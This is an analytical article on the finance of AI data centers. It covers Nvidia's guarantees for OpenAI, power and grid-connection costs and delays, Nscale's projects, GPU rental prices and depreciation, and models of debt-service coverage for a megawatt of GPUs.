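Finance is circular when a supplier's own money comes back to it as sales, which can make demand look stronger than it is. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's deals with OpenAI have raised this worry. Nvidia reportedly considered guaranteeing about $250 billion in Ohio before settling on $105 billion.

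Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that "OpenAI will pay the lease." Nvidia is guaranteeing the rent and power, and pays only if OpenAI defaults. It is not buying the chips for OpenAI. About the platforms, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore told investors that outside capital eases the concern because Nvidia's part is limited. His bank advised Nvidia on the Ohio deal, but he is right about whose money is at stake.

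Still, Nvidia helps create its own sales by providing this backing. It expects each generation of equipment at the Ohio site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Nvidia (2026). SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord, and OpenAI already owns a stake in it.

The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Roytburg quotes, calls the platform support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia can afford it out of its profit on the chips, even if some projects go badly. Its gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to July, so if $60 of a $100 project went to Nvidia, it would earn about $45 of gross profit. Paying the full $25 of support later would still leave it with about $20.

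Two of Nvidia's other arrangements are closer to circular. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion of equity in the company that buys Nvidia GPUs for xAI, so some of that money could return to Nvidia as sales. Under the $36 billion of rental agreements, neoclouds buy Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them, though they can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more. If demand is weak, Nvidia has to rent chips it sold to the neoclouds. If demand holds up, Nvidia may pay little and could even receive a share of the neoclouds' revenue. Serving companies then also get GPUs that a neocloud might not have bought with only a startup's promise to rent them.

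The guarantees are also most likely to cost Nvidia money in a bad market. The State of AI explains that after a default in Ohio, Nvidia would owe the gap between a guaranteed minimum and whatever a new lease or sale brought in. Nvidia argues that other tenants could use the site, and in a normal market they probably could. But if OpenAI had just failed to pay its rent, other AI companies might be cutting back too, and Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling.

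## Who pays for the power, and what if it arrives late?

Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio cover some power payments as well as rent. Electricity costs little compared with the computing it powers, but a data center earns nothing until electricity reaches it, and the wait for a connection can last longer than a GPU contract.

### The electricity bill

One watt of computing that runs all year uses 8.76 kilowatt-hours. Cooling and other equipment in the building use more, and Tunguz allows for them with a multiplier of 1.3. He takes the price of power from Core Scientific's filings, which show 6.6 to 7.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 7 cents:

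8.76 kilowatt-hours × 1.3 × $0.07 ≈ $0.80 per watt per year

CoreWeave collects a little over $9 for the same watt, so electricity costs about 9% of its revenue, or 21 cents of each $2.36 GPU-hour. On a new contract at $20 per watt, electricity would cost 4% of revenue.

If the price of power doubled to 14 cents and every firm in the chain passed on the whole increase, the serving company in Tunguz's model would pay $9.80 per watt instead of $9, and its gross margin would fall from 40% to 35%. The 94% rent increase that Baseten's suppliers warned of would eliminate the margin. Cheaper power would save only about 6 cents per GPU-hour in West Texas, where Tunguz puts the price closer to 5 cents.

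The utility bills the landlord, Core Scientific, for the power the site uses. Core Scientific passes that bill on to CoreWeave, on top of a base rent of $100 to $115 per kilowatt per month. CoreWeave recovers the cost in the price of a GPU-hour, and the serving company recovers it in the price of tokens. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $66 per kilowatt per month. Added to the lowest base rent, that makes $166 a month, or about $1.99 per watt per year, close to Tunguz's figure of $1.98 for the landlord.

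If power prices rise, a neocloud that has sold GPU-hours at a fixed price pays the extra cost until the contract ends, unless the contract allows a surcharge. The increase then reaches the serving company at renewal, when much larger changes in GPU rents will probably hide it.

### What a connection costs

A developer has to pay for its power connection, or promise to, long before any customer pays for computing. The developer may be a landlord, which recovers the cost through rent, or a neocloud that builds its own sites.

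| Commitment | What it pays for | If the site is late or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and grid upgrades | The equipment and lines that bring power to the site | The developer has spent the money and can't easily move the equipment |
| Utility deposit | Assurance that the developer will use the connection | The cash stays tied up, and the utility may keep it if the developer withdraws |
| Minimum-payment tariff | A share of the power the site reserved, used or not | The developer has no tenant to pass the charge on to |
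| Power purchase agreement | A power plant's output for years, at an agreed price | The buyer may have to resell the power at a loss |
| On-site turbines, engines or fuel cells | The site's own supply | The loan payments continue, perhaps with no other customer for the power |
| Batteries | Backup, and extra power for short peaks | The batteries age without earning anything |

Utilities want minimum payments because they borrow too. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never fills up, its other customers have to pay for it. At the prices above, a 100-megawatt data center running at full capacity has an electricity bill of about $80 million a year. If its tariff set a minimum of 80% of that bill (an assumed figure), it would owe $64 million a year even with no tenants. The minimum would have little effect on a busy data center, whose bill would be higher than that anyway.

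In July 2026, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, proposed a one-off charge for large data centers. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that a developer would pay £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer. The developer would get the money back when the power came on, but would lose it by leaving the queue early. Ofgem wants to deter speculative projects, after offers to connect large users grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025.

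For a 90-megawatt site, the fee would be £21 million to £64 million. A developer that borrowed the higher amount at 8% would pay about £5 million a year in interest, which Ofgem wouldn't refund. That is affordable for one good site but expensive for a developer that holds places for ten sites and expects to build two. *Pay to Stay* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, predicts that the fee and new project deadlines will cause "an outright cull" of the queue. The consultation closed on 16 September.

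Some US regulators refuse to connect projects that don't bring their own power, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The developer then has to finance a power plant as well as a data center.

### How long the wait is

The median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from connection request to commercial operation, according to figures Feeley cites from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The lab's *Queued Up* (2025) gives 55 months for projects built in 2024, 36 for 2015 and 22 for 2008.

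These figures are for connecting generators, which supply electricity to the grid. Data centers draw electricity from it and usually connect through a separate process, so their wait may be much shorter or longer. Feeley uses the 61 months to argue that a buyer with money but no power is about five years from earning revenue. He is stretching a generator statistic, though he is probably right that a site with working power is worth much more than one without it.

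The median also counts only the projects that developers finished. The American Public Power Association, summarising Berkeley Lab's latest edition, reports that 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75%. The wait may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years for generators that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years.

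Generator queues still affect data centers indirectly. A utility may be unable to promise more power until new plants open, and a power purchase agreement with an unbuilt plant is useful only once that plant has its own grid connection.

### What six months of delay costs

If a developer has borrowed $1 billion at 8%, a six-month delay costs:

$1 billion × 8% × ½ year = $40 million of interest

Late power costs the developer less if it hasn't drawn the whole loan. In August, Nscale (2026), a London-based neocloud, announced delayed-draw loans of up to $1.85 billion for a site in Texas and $1.2 billion for one in North Carolina, mainly to buy GPUs. If Nscale had drawn both loans in full, six months of interest at an assumed 8% would be $122 million. If it learned early that the power would be late, it could put off buying GPUs and pay only the fees on the undrawn loans, so delays are most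 expensive once the GPUs have arrived.

The revenue lost to a delay can be much larger than the interest. $1 billion buys 20,000 GPUs at an assumed $50,000 each, and they need about 46 megawatts. At $9 of revenue per watt per year, they would bring in $207 million in six months. The neocloud loses that money if the customer's contract ends on a fixed date. If the contract instead runs for a fixed number of years from the day the GPUs start working, the neocloud gets most of the money later, from older GPUs.

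If the loan's final date is fixed, a delay also raises the monthly payments. Suppose the neocloud planned to repay the $1 billion in equal monthly payments over five years and expected debt service coverage of 1.15. After a six-month delay in which it pays only interest, it has 54 months left to repay the same principal. Its monthly payment rises from $20.3 million to $22.1 million, and its coverage falls to about 1.05. It would then breach a covenant like the one on CoreWeave's March loan, even though the GPUs were working and the customer was paying in full.

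Developers can therefore justify paying a lot for power that comes sooner. If on-site power costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7, it adds $0.80 per watt per year. At annual revenue of $9 per watt, six months of revenue is $4.50, which would cover that extra cost for more than five years. At $20 per watt, it would cover more than twelve years. This comparison overstates the case for on-site power when a late start only postpones the revenue, but it shows why electricity prices rarely determine which power source developers choose.

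A serving company doesn't pay its supplier's interest directly, but in the earlier example of a four-year, $300 million contract, it has prepaid $75 million for about 2,140 GPUs. If they come six months late, it has to turn customers away or rent elsewhere. Each extra dollar per GPU-hour for replacements adds about $9.4 million to its costs over the six months. Whether it can recover the prepayment depends on the contract's terms for late delivery and whether the supplier still has the money.

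### Loughton: a late grid connection

Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs at Loughton, in Essex, by the first quarter of 2027, with Microsoft as the main tenant. The site would start with 50 megawatts and could grow to 90 (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). Ingham reports that Nscale expected grid power by the end of 2026 but has since learned that it won't arrive until the 2030s.

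Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported in July that Nscale could either wait for the grid or find temporary power. Waiting risked stiff penalties because customers had already committed to the site. Nscale discussed fuel cells with Bloom Energy, according to BTW Media's *Nscale explores on-site power after grid delays Essex AI data centre project*. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

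BTW Media also reports that more than 100 UK projects were considering gas generation. BCLP's *The energy nexus* (2026) explains that generating power from gas on site requires a connection to the gas network. A developer trying to avoid a delay in its grid connection may therefore have trouble getting a gas connection instead. At Loughton, the temporary supply would also have to last at least three years. Nscale would have to finance it more like a permanent power plant, but might have little use for it once the grid connection arrived.

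In October, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of Loughton. The newspaper gave no reason, and Microsoft declined to comment (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). The delay is an obvious explanation, but neither company has confirmed it.

Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was exploring other power sources there, as well as other UK sites. It called its relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term" and said the "London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts."

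That may well be true, since the two companies' other projects are abroad. But those projects can run late for other reasons. Dina reports that Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. Wheatley mentions cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire at a site in Norway.

### West Virginia: a campus with its own power plant

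Nscale plans to power its Monarch campus in West Virginia without the public grid. When it agreed to buy the site in March 2026, it expected on-site generation to supply 2 gigawatts by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts by 2031 (Nscale, 2026). Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option* describes an off-grid campus where Nscale owns the land, the gas plant, the buildings and the GPUs. Nscale therefore has to raise the money that a utility, a landlord and a neocloud would normally raise separately.

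The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* puts the cost of the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion. Chips account for $47 billion of that, and the other $24 billion pays for the plant, the buildings and everything else. If the plant is late, $47 billion worth of chips could sit idle without power.

An off-grid plant is also riskier for lenders than one connected to the grid, because it can sell power only to the campus. If the tenant leaves, the plant, the GPUs and the buildings all stop earning income. A lender might still prefer this site to one with no power, since a new tenant could move in without waiting for a grid connection.

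Monarch has already lost one prospective tenant. In March, Nscale announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 gigawatts, to be delivered from late 2027. A letter of intent usually doesn't commit the customer to buy, and The Next Web reports that Microsoft left the project in the summer. In August, Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 megawatts for six years, for up to $44.6 billion. That is about $16 per watt per year, well above CoreWeave's average but below the price of its newest contracts.

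Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements when it filed to go public in September, according to Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for the campus. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or open the project on time, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese article that relays press reports on the filing.

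This makes the contract hard to borrow against, because lenders can't fully rely on it until Nscale has the money and the power plant works. Someone else has to take the construction risk first, such as Nscale's shareholders or a company willing to guarantee completion.

Nscale is small compared with what it has promised to build. Dina reports that it expects revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If it had already borrowed the entire $30 billion at 8%, a six-month delay would cost $1.2 billion in interest, almost four times those nine months of revenue. The actual cost should be lower, because part of the $30 billion will be equity and Nscale will presumably draw the loans in stages.

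By the end of September, Nscale's debt had reached $5.5 billion, up from $137.4 million three months earlier. Eastmoney reports that the company told regulators in November that "we will require additional capital", having previously said its resources would last at least 12 months, and that it may postpone its share sale to the first quarter of 2027. Nscale's August loans for Texas and North Carolina both received investment-grade ratings, so lenders will back its projects on the right terms. But together the loans cover only about a tenth of what Monarch needs.

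If Anthropic did leave Monarch, it would probably look for the same 460 megawatts elsewhere. That is enough power for about 200,000 GPUs at 2.3 kilowatts each, roughly seven times as many as a serving company with $1 billion of revenue would need in Tunguz's model. Other large customers may also be looking for replacement capacity. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large US data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. A serving company whose GPUs were late would have to compete with these customers for replacements, and most of them have more money and better credit.

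## How long does a GPU keep earning?

CoreWeave's August loan lasts five years, but the customer contracts behind it last about three, so its lenders need CoreWeave to rent the GPUs to new customers at a decent price in years four and five. Arguments about whether it can are often confusing because a GPU's "life" can mean three things. Its physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost in its accounts. Its earning life lasts as long as customers will pay more to use it than it costs to run.

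Physical failure probably isn't the main limit on how long a GPU keeps earning. At the 9% yearly failure rate that McNulty cites, 62% of a cluster's GPUs would still be working after five years even if the owner made no repairs. The rate counts interruptions to a training run, so it presumably includes some chips that were repaired and used again.

### When to keep an old chip running

Once an owner has bought a GPU, it makes sense to keep it running as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, whatever the purchase price was. An H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. At Tunguz's figure of $1.98 per watt per year, space and power cost 29 cents an hour. Assuming repairs and staff add another 15 cents, any rent above about 45 cents an hour is worth taking. An owner that can't get out of its building lease should accept even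 less, since it has to pay for the space anyway.

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that this running cost is the floor for the rent when a first contract ends. The owner usually can't sell the machines instead, because the loan agreements at CoreWeave, Nscale and IREN, another neocloud, don't allow it in the ordinary course of business. The ceiling is what it would cost the customer to produce the same computing itself. Microsoft, which provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, builds its own data centers, so it can threaten to do that. A serving company without data centers can only threaten to switch suppliers, which is a weak threat in a shortage.

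If power is scarce, an owner may make more money by removing a profitable old chip and giving its power to a new one. Parekh reports that in late November 2026 SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and $10 to $12 for chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Assuming the H200 uses 1.3 kilowatts and the Blackwell chip 2.3, the old chip would earn roughly $34 per watt per year at those prices and the new one $38 to $46. Financing the new chip, at a price of $50,000 and 8% interest over five years, costs about $5.40 per watt per year. Replacement therefore pays only if the new chip rents for more than about $10.30 an hour, which is near the bottom of SpaceX's range.

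The test slightly favours replacement, because it assumes the new chip will earn that rent for five years and ignores the revenue lost during the swap. An older building may also lack the liquid cooling that the newest racks need. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites power constraints and legacy infrastructure as reasons old GPUs stay profitable.

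### What H100s have rented for

The longest public price series for the H100 is an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as an hourly weighted average of rents at large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, with more weight given to large clouds. For the H100, the firm also blends in surveys of contract prices. It publishes a separate range for one-year contracts, which excludes the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market.

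| Period | Composite index, $ per GPU-hour | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Not given | 2.10–2.70 |

The composite fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. The midpoint of the one-year range fell 43%, from about $2.98 to $1.70. One-year renters never paid close to $6.62, so most owners lost less than 57% of their rent.

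The composite also did not reflect the recovery, staying at about $2.80 through March 2026 while the one-year midpoint rose 38% to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Memory prices had also jumped, making new servers so expensive that some neoclouds delayed their orders, which left renters competing for the GPUs already in place.

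Rents kept rising into the autumn. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July. By late November B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August, according to figures in Parekh's article.

GPU rental prices have recently started to fall. Parekh reports that an index of rental deals from Ornn, a company that publishes GPU prices, was down 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and down 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from between $15 and $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also offering about 50,000 H200s at $5, 23% below the market rate of $6.53, because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on them.

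On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers may add to the excess by sending some of those chips to the US market. But even a $5 rate for an H200 is well over twice the rate on a one-year H100 contract in October 2025, so rents are falling from a very high level.

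JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise 43% in 2027, from 16.3 million to 23.3 million. Shipments were on course to rise 61% in 2026, but GPU rents still went up. A glut in 2027 would therefore probably require demand to grow more slowly than in 2026.

### Why the same chip has several prices

On-demand prices tend to stay flat for months and then jump. SemiAnalysis explains that owners set a fixed price and change it only when too many GPUs are idle or none are left. Posted on-demand prices can therefore stay flat during a shortage. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out.

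Spot capacity is spare computing that the owner can take back at short notice, so it's usually cheap, but its price moves with demand. In early 2026 some customers were paying Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on these terms.

Long contracts normally cost less per hour because they assure the owner of income, and the discount in 2026 has been very large. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts CoreWeave's three-to-six-month contracts at about $40 million per megawatt per year and IREN's recent three-year contracts at more than $20 million. Five-year contracts range from $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At about 26 cents per GPU-hour for each $1 million per megawatt per year, the hourly price is about $10.50 for the short contracts, more than $5.25 for the three-year contracts, and $2.55 to $4.90 for the five-year contracts.

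Some of that gap exists because a few of the five-year contracts date from before the 2026 rise. The rest partly reflects owners' expectations, since an owner that accepts much less per hour to lock in five years presumably expects short-term rents to fall.

### What the longer contracts imply about later rents

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, makes that forecast explicit. It compares estimated prices for contracts of different lengths. If a three-year contract costs 69% of the one-month price on average and a five-year contract costs 54%, the last two years must be much cheaper than the first three:

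(5 × 53.8% − 3 × 69.1%) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%

Those are the figures for the B200. The table gives the same calculation for other chips.

| GPU | Five-year price as a share of the one-month price | Implied rent in years four and five | Age when the five years end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 11.3 years |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 9.4 years |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 7.8 years |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 7.5 years |
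| B300 | 54% | 43% | 6.5 years |

Ornn's analysts produce these prices, and nobody has to trade at them. Most date from August, before the autumn peak. Still, they suggest that a B200 will keep earning into its eighth year, though at less than a third of its current monthly rent.

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, holds its price best, perhaps because it has already lost most of its premium. Ornn also finds that it can be the cheapest chip for serving some open-weight models. Under ordinary conditions, serving gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, cost 29 cents per million output tokens on A100s, 64 cents on H100s and 47 cents on B200s. The exact gap between the A100 and H100 is unreliable because different testers measured them with different software. Serving an older conventional model cost slightly more on the A100 than on the H100, and almost twice as much as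 on the B200. But a host that serves models like gpt-oss-120b to customers who don't need fast answers has a reason to rent old chips.

Demand for A100s has grown. Across the on-demand providers that Ornn tracks, the share of A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, even though the providers listed 13% more. About 37% more A100 capacity was therefore in use, and the spot price was 20% higher. Ornn doesn't claim that open-weight models caused this growth.

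### CoreWeave's renewals

CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the best-known example of a long-lived GPU. The company had just signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. It called the price "attractive" but did not disclose it.

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that prices for older GPU generations were at or above where they had been "years ago". Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, later made a much weaker claim, comparing current prices with those "about a year ago". In August 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost $1.50 to $2.00 an hour per GPU, close to its lowest price. Agrawal also said that only a very limited part of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so CoreWeave didn't yet have much evidence.

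In November CoreWeave's Intrator said that over 130,000 GPUs would come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) goes further in its headline than he did. He described customers competing for the chips, but they may not have signed anything. Each dollar per GPU-hour on 130,000 GPUs is worth $1.1 billion a year, so CoreWeave could lose substantial revenue if the price cuts that followed later that month continue.

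Agrawal told analysts that a typical first contract repays all the debt on its equipment. If that's right, CoreWeave can keep whatever the second contract brings in after running costs, and can survive a low renewal price. Its August loan is an exception because it outlasts the contracts.

### The argument over depreciation

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its accounting life, usually in equal yearly amounts. For a $50,000 GPU, the yearly expense is $12,500 over four years, $10,000 over five, or $8,333 over six. The choice of accounting life changes reported profit but not the owner's cash.

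According to Feeley, CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, and Nebius lengthened its depreciation period from four years to five in January 2026. Amazon, however, shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025 because AI technology was changing faster.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment. He said they shouldn't do this because Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every two or three years.

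Depreciating CoreWeave's equipment over five years instead of six could eliminate its forecast adjusted operating income for 2026. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*, reports that the company had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in mid-2026, mostly GPUs. About $11.9 billion of its equipment and sites was still under construction. That change would add about $1.2 billion to yearly costs on the remaining $35 billion or so. In August CoreWeave forecast adjusted operating income of $960 million to $1.15 billion for the whole of 2026. This estimate of the added cost is rough because some of the equipment isn't GPUs and some is already partly depreciated.

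Owners can point to renewals as evidence that GPUs keep earning for years. SemiAnalysis, which also helps arrange rentals, reported in spring 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Srivastava of Baseten, which rents its GPUs and so can't raise its reported profit by assuming a longer life, put the useful life at nine years, according to Podcast Digest. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle still list prices for some chips from 2014 and 2016, though that doesn't prove anyone is paying them.

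These renewals are good evidence that GPUs keep earning for longer than Burry's two or three years. But the critics can be right about profits even if the chips last. By Ornn's estimates, a B200 earns 77% of its five-year rent in the first three years. An owner who depreciates the chip evenly over six years would have expensed only half its purchase cost by then, so early profits would be overstated and later ones understated.

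Both sides also relied on evidence from unusual markets. Burry wrote when H100 rents were near their lowest, and the renewals came during a severe shortage. CoreWeave's 2027 renewals will be a better test, particularly if new chips are easy to get by then.

### When the GPUs are worth less than the loan

Feeley uses the 57% fall to argue that borrowers can end up owing more on GPU loans than the collateral is worth. In his example, a neocloud borrows $700 million against a $1 billion cluster. If the cluster's value falls by 57%, as the H100 index did, it's worth $430 million after two years.

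Feeley says the $700 million is the debt before any repayments. If the neocloud repays equal amounts of principal over five years, it owes $420 million after two, so the GPUs are still worth just enough to cover the loan. The table compares this case with slower repayment and other falls in GPU value. The 43% column uses the fall in one-year H100 contract prices over the same period.

| Repayment | Owed after two years | Value falls 43%, to $570 million | Value falls 57%, to $430 million | Value falls 70%, to $300 million |
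|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal principal over five years | $420 million | $150 million to spare | $10 million to spare | $120 million short |
| Equal principal over six years | $467 million | $103 million to spare | $37 million short | $167 million short |
| Interest only for a year, then equal principal over four | $525 million | $45 million to spare | $95 million short | $225 million short |
| All principal at the end | $700 million | $130 million short | $270 million short | $400 million short |

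Feeley's warning therefore applies most strongly to loans that put off repayment. CoreWeave repays principal on its GPU loans over their term, but a neocloud that uses a bridge loan or an ordinary bond may repay no principal until the debt matures.

A neocloud doesn't default just because its GPUs would sell for less than it owes on them. As long as the customer pays its rent, the lenders get their money on schedule. They lose money if the customer stops paying, or if the neocloud needs a new loan and can't borrow enough against the same GPUs.

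When a loan outlasts the customer's contract, repaying it depends on the rent the next customer pays. In the earlier example, a startup's supplier has a five-year loan on 2,000 GPUs. The loan costs $1.19 per GPU-hour, and space and power add about 52 cents, for a total of $1.71 before staff and repairs. By Ornn's B200 figures, rent in years four and five is about 45% of the rent on a three-year contract. If the startup signed for three years at $5.25, the next customer would pay about $2.34, which is enough to cover the $1.71. If it signed at CoreWeave's average of $2.36, the next customer would pay only $1.05. The startup's contract would have to be at about $3.80 or more for the next customer's rent to cover the $1.71.

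So loans made at 2026 GPU rents have a reasonable margin for an ordinary decline in rents. That margin is much smaller if the end of the shortage has already lowered rents when the decline starts.

### Who gains from high rents

High rents make old GPUs worth keeping, give lenders better collateral and let neoclouds renew on good terms. But those rents are also the largest cost for a serving company that rents its GPUs. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions this year. B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. A host that rented new GPUs and had to match falling token prices would have lost margin, because its GPU costs rose while its revenue per token fell.

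Falling rents help serving companies, except those with long take-or-pay contracts, which keep paying the old price while new competitors rent the same chips for less. Baseten's B200 leases were due for renewal in October 2026, weeks before B200 rents peaked. Any serving company that signed a three-year contract that month will still be paying the October 2026 rate in 2029, and its supplier's lenders may be relying on those payments.

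## Can a data center built with debt earn back its cost?

A data center full of new GPUs can repay its loans with a wide margin at the prices CoreWeave quotes for new contracts, but it couldn't make its payments at the average price CoreWeave collects from existing customers. A model of a single megawatt, enough to power about 435 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, shows the minimum price needed to cover those payments.

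### What a megawatt costs

Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, has estimated the cost of a one-gigawatt site using Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the site would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. The racks would therefore cost $32.4 million per megawatt, or $28 million at Morgan Stanley's lower estimate of about $8 million per rack.

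GB300 racks cost about the same per megawatt. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the price at about $5 million a rack, based on purchase orders reviewed in August 2026. That is $28 million to $33 million per megawatt at the 150 to 180 kilowatts per rack that Tunguz uses, or $36 million to $38 million at the 132 to 140 kilowatts in Supermicro's specifications. The price per GPU is about $69,000, well above the $50,000 assumed in earlier examples, so a GB300 bought now needs a higher rent than in those examples to earn back its cost.

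The model uses a rack cost of $32 million per megawatt. It adds no sales tax because most US states exempt data center equipment, according to Epoch AI. The figure could be too low if Foxconn's gigawatt includes the power for cooling. In that case, applying Tunguz's multiplier of 1.3 for cooling and other overhead would raise the rack cost to $42 million per megawatt of computing.

A landlord charges about $2 million per megawatt per year for the building and power. If repairs, staff, network connections and insurance add another $1.8 million, running costs total $3.8 million. That assumption looks reasonable, because CoreWeave's costs in the third quarter of 2026, before depreciation, interest and stock-based pay, work out to about $3.5 million per megawatt per year.

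### Can it make the loan payments?

Suppose the neocloud borrows 90% of the equipment cost, or $28.8 million, and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years. Lenders may not lend that much, since the company that buys GPUs for xAI borrowed 62.5%.

The payments are $7.1 million a year at 7.5% interest, the top of the range for the loan CoreWeave was planning in November. They are $8.6 million at 15%, close to the yield on its riskiest bonds. New four- and five-year contracts start at about $20 million of revenue per megawatt, so at the lower interest rate:

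debt service coverage = ($20 million − $3.8 million) ÷ $7.1 million ≈ 2.3

At 15% interest, coverage is still 1.9. CoreWeave's lenders have required coverage of at least 1.15 on one recent loan and 1.35 on others. To reach coverage of 1.3, the site must earn $13.1 million in revenue at 7.5% interest, or $15 million at 15%.

At $20 million of revenue, the owners would keep about $9.1 million a year after loan payments and before tax, so they would recover their $3.2 million investment in about four months. Profits like that attract competitors, which is a good reason to doubt that prices will stay so high. They are also why a neocloud would want to sign five-year contracts now.

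Some new contracts pay less. In the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors found, revenue ranges from $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt. Coverage on new equipment would be 0.8 at the bottom of that range and 2.1 at the top.

### What could go wrong

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Yearly revenue | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 2.3 |
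| Price 25% lower | $15 million | 1.6 |
| Price 50% lower | $10 million | 0.9 |
| Customers pay for only 65% of the GPUs | $13 million | 1.3 |
| Interest at 15% | $20 million | 1.9 |
| Equipment costs $42 million | $20 million | 1.7 |
| Power arrives six months late, final repayment date unchanged | $20 million once open | 2.1 |
| Three-year contract, loan repaid in three years | $20 million | 1.5 |
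| Three-year contract, five-year loan, renewal at 45% of the first price | $9 million in years four and five | 0.7 in those years |

Whether the data center earns back its cost depends most on the price it charges and the share of its GPUs that customers pay for. Doubling the interest rate costs the owner about $1.5 million a year, as much as a 7% price cut. Electricity matters even less than interest. Foxconn expects a power bill of $1.3 million per megawatt, compared with Tunguz's $0.8 million, but using Foxconn's figure would lower coverage only from 2.3 to 2.2.

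A take-or-pay contract protects the owner from falling prices and idle GPUs until it ends, as long as the customer can pay. The contract's length therefore matters a great deal. In the last row, which uses Ornn's estimate of how far B200 rents will fall after three years, the owner cannot make its payments from that year's revenue.

The owner wouldn't necessarily default. After three years it would still owe $12.8 million, but it would have collected about $27 million more than its loan payments. If it had saved that surplus, it could repay the balance twice over. It would need to borrow again or use cash from elsewhere if it had spent the surplus on another data center. Loans of this kind usually let the parent company take the surplus, and a fast-growing neocloud has many other uses for it.

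Several modest problems together would also push coverage below 1. With prices 25% lower, customers for 80% of the GPUs and interest at 15%, it falls to 0.95.

### Why CoreWeave's average price is so much lower

CoreWeave's revenue averages about $9 million per megawatt, which would give the new equipment coverage of only 0.7. But that average comes from an older fleet, and CoreWeave signed many of the contracts before rents rose in 2026.

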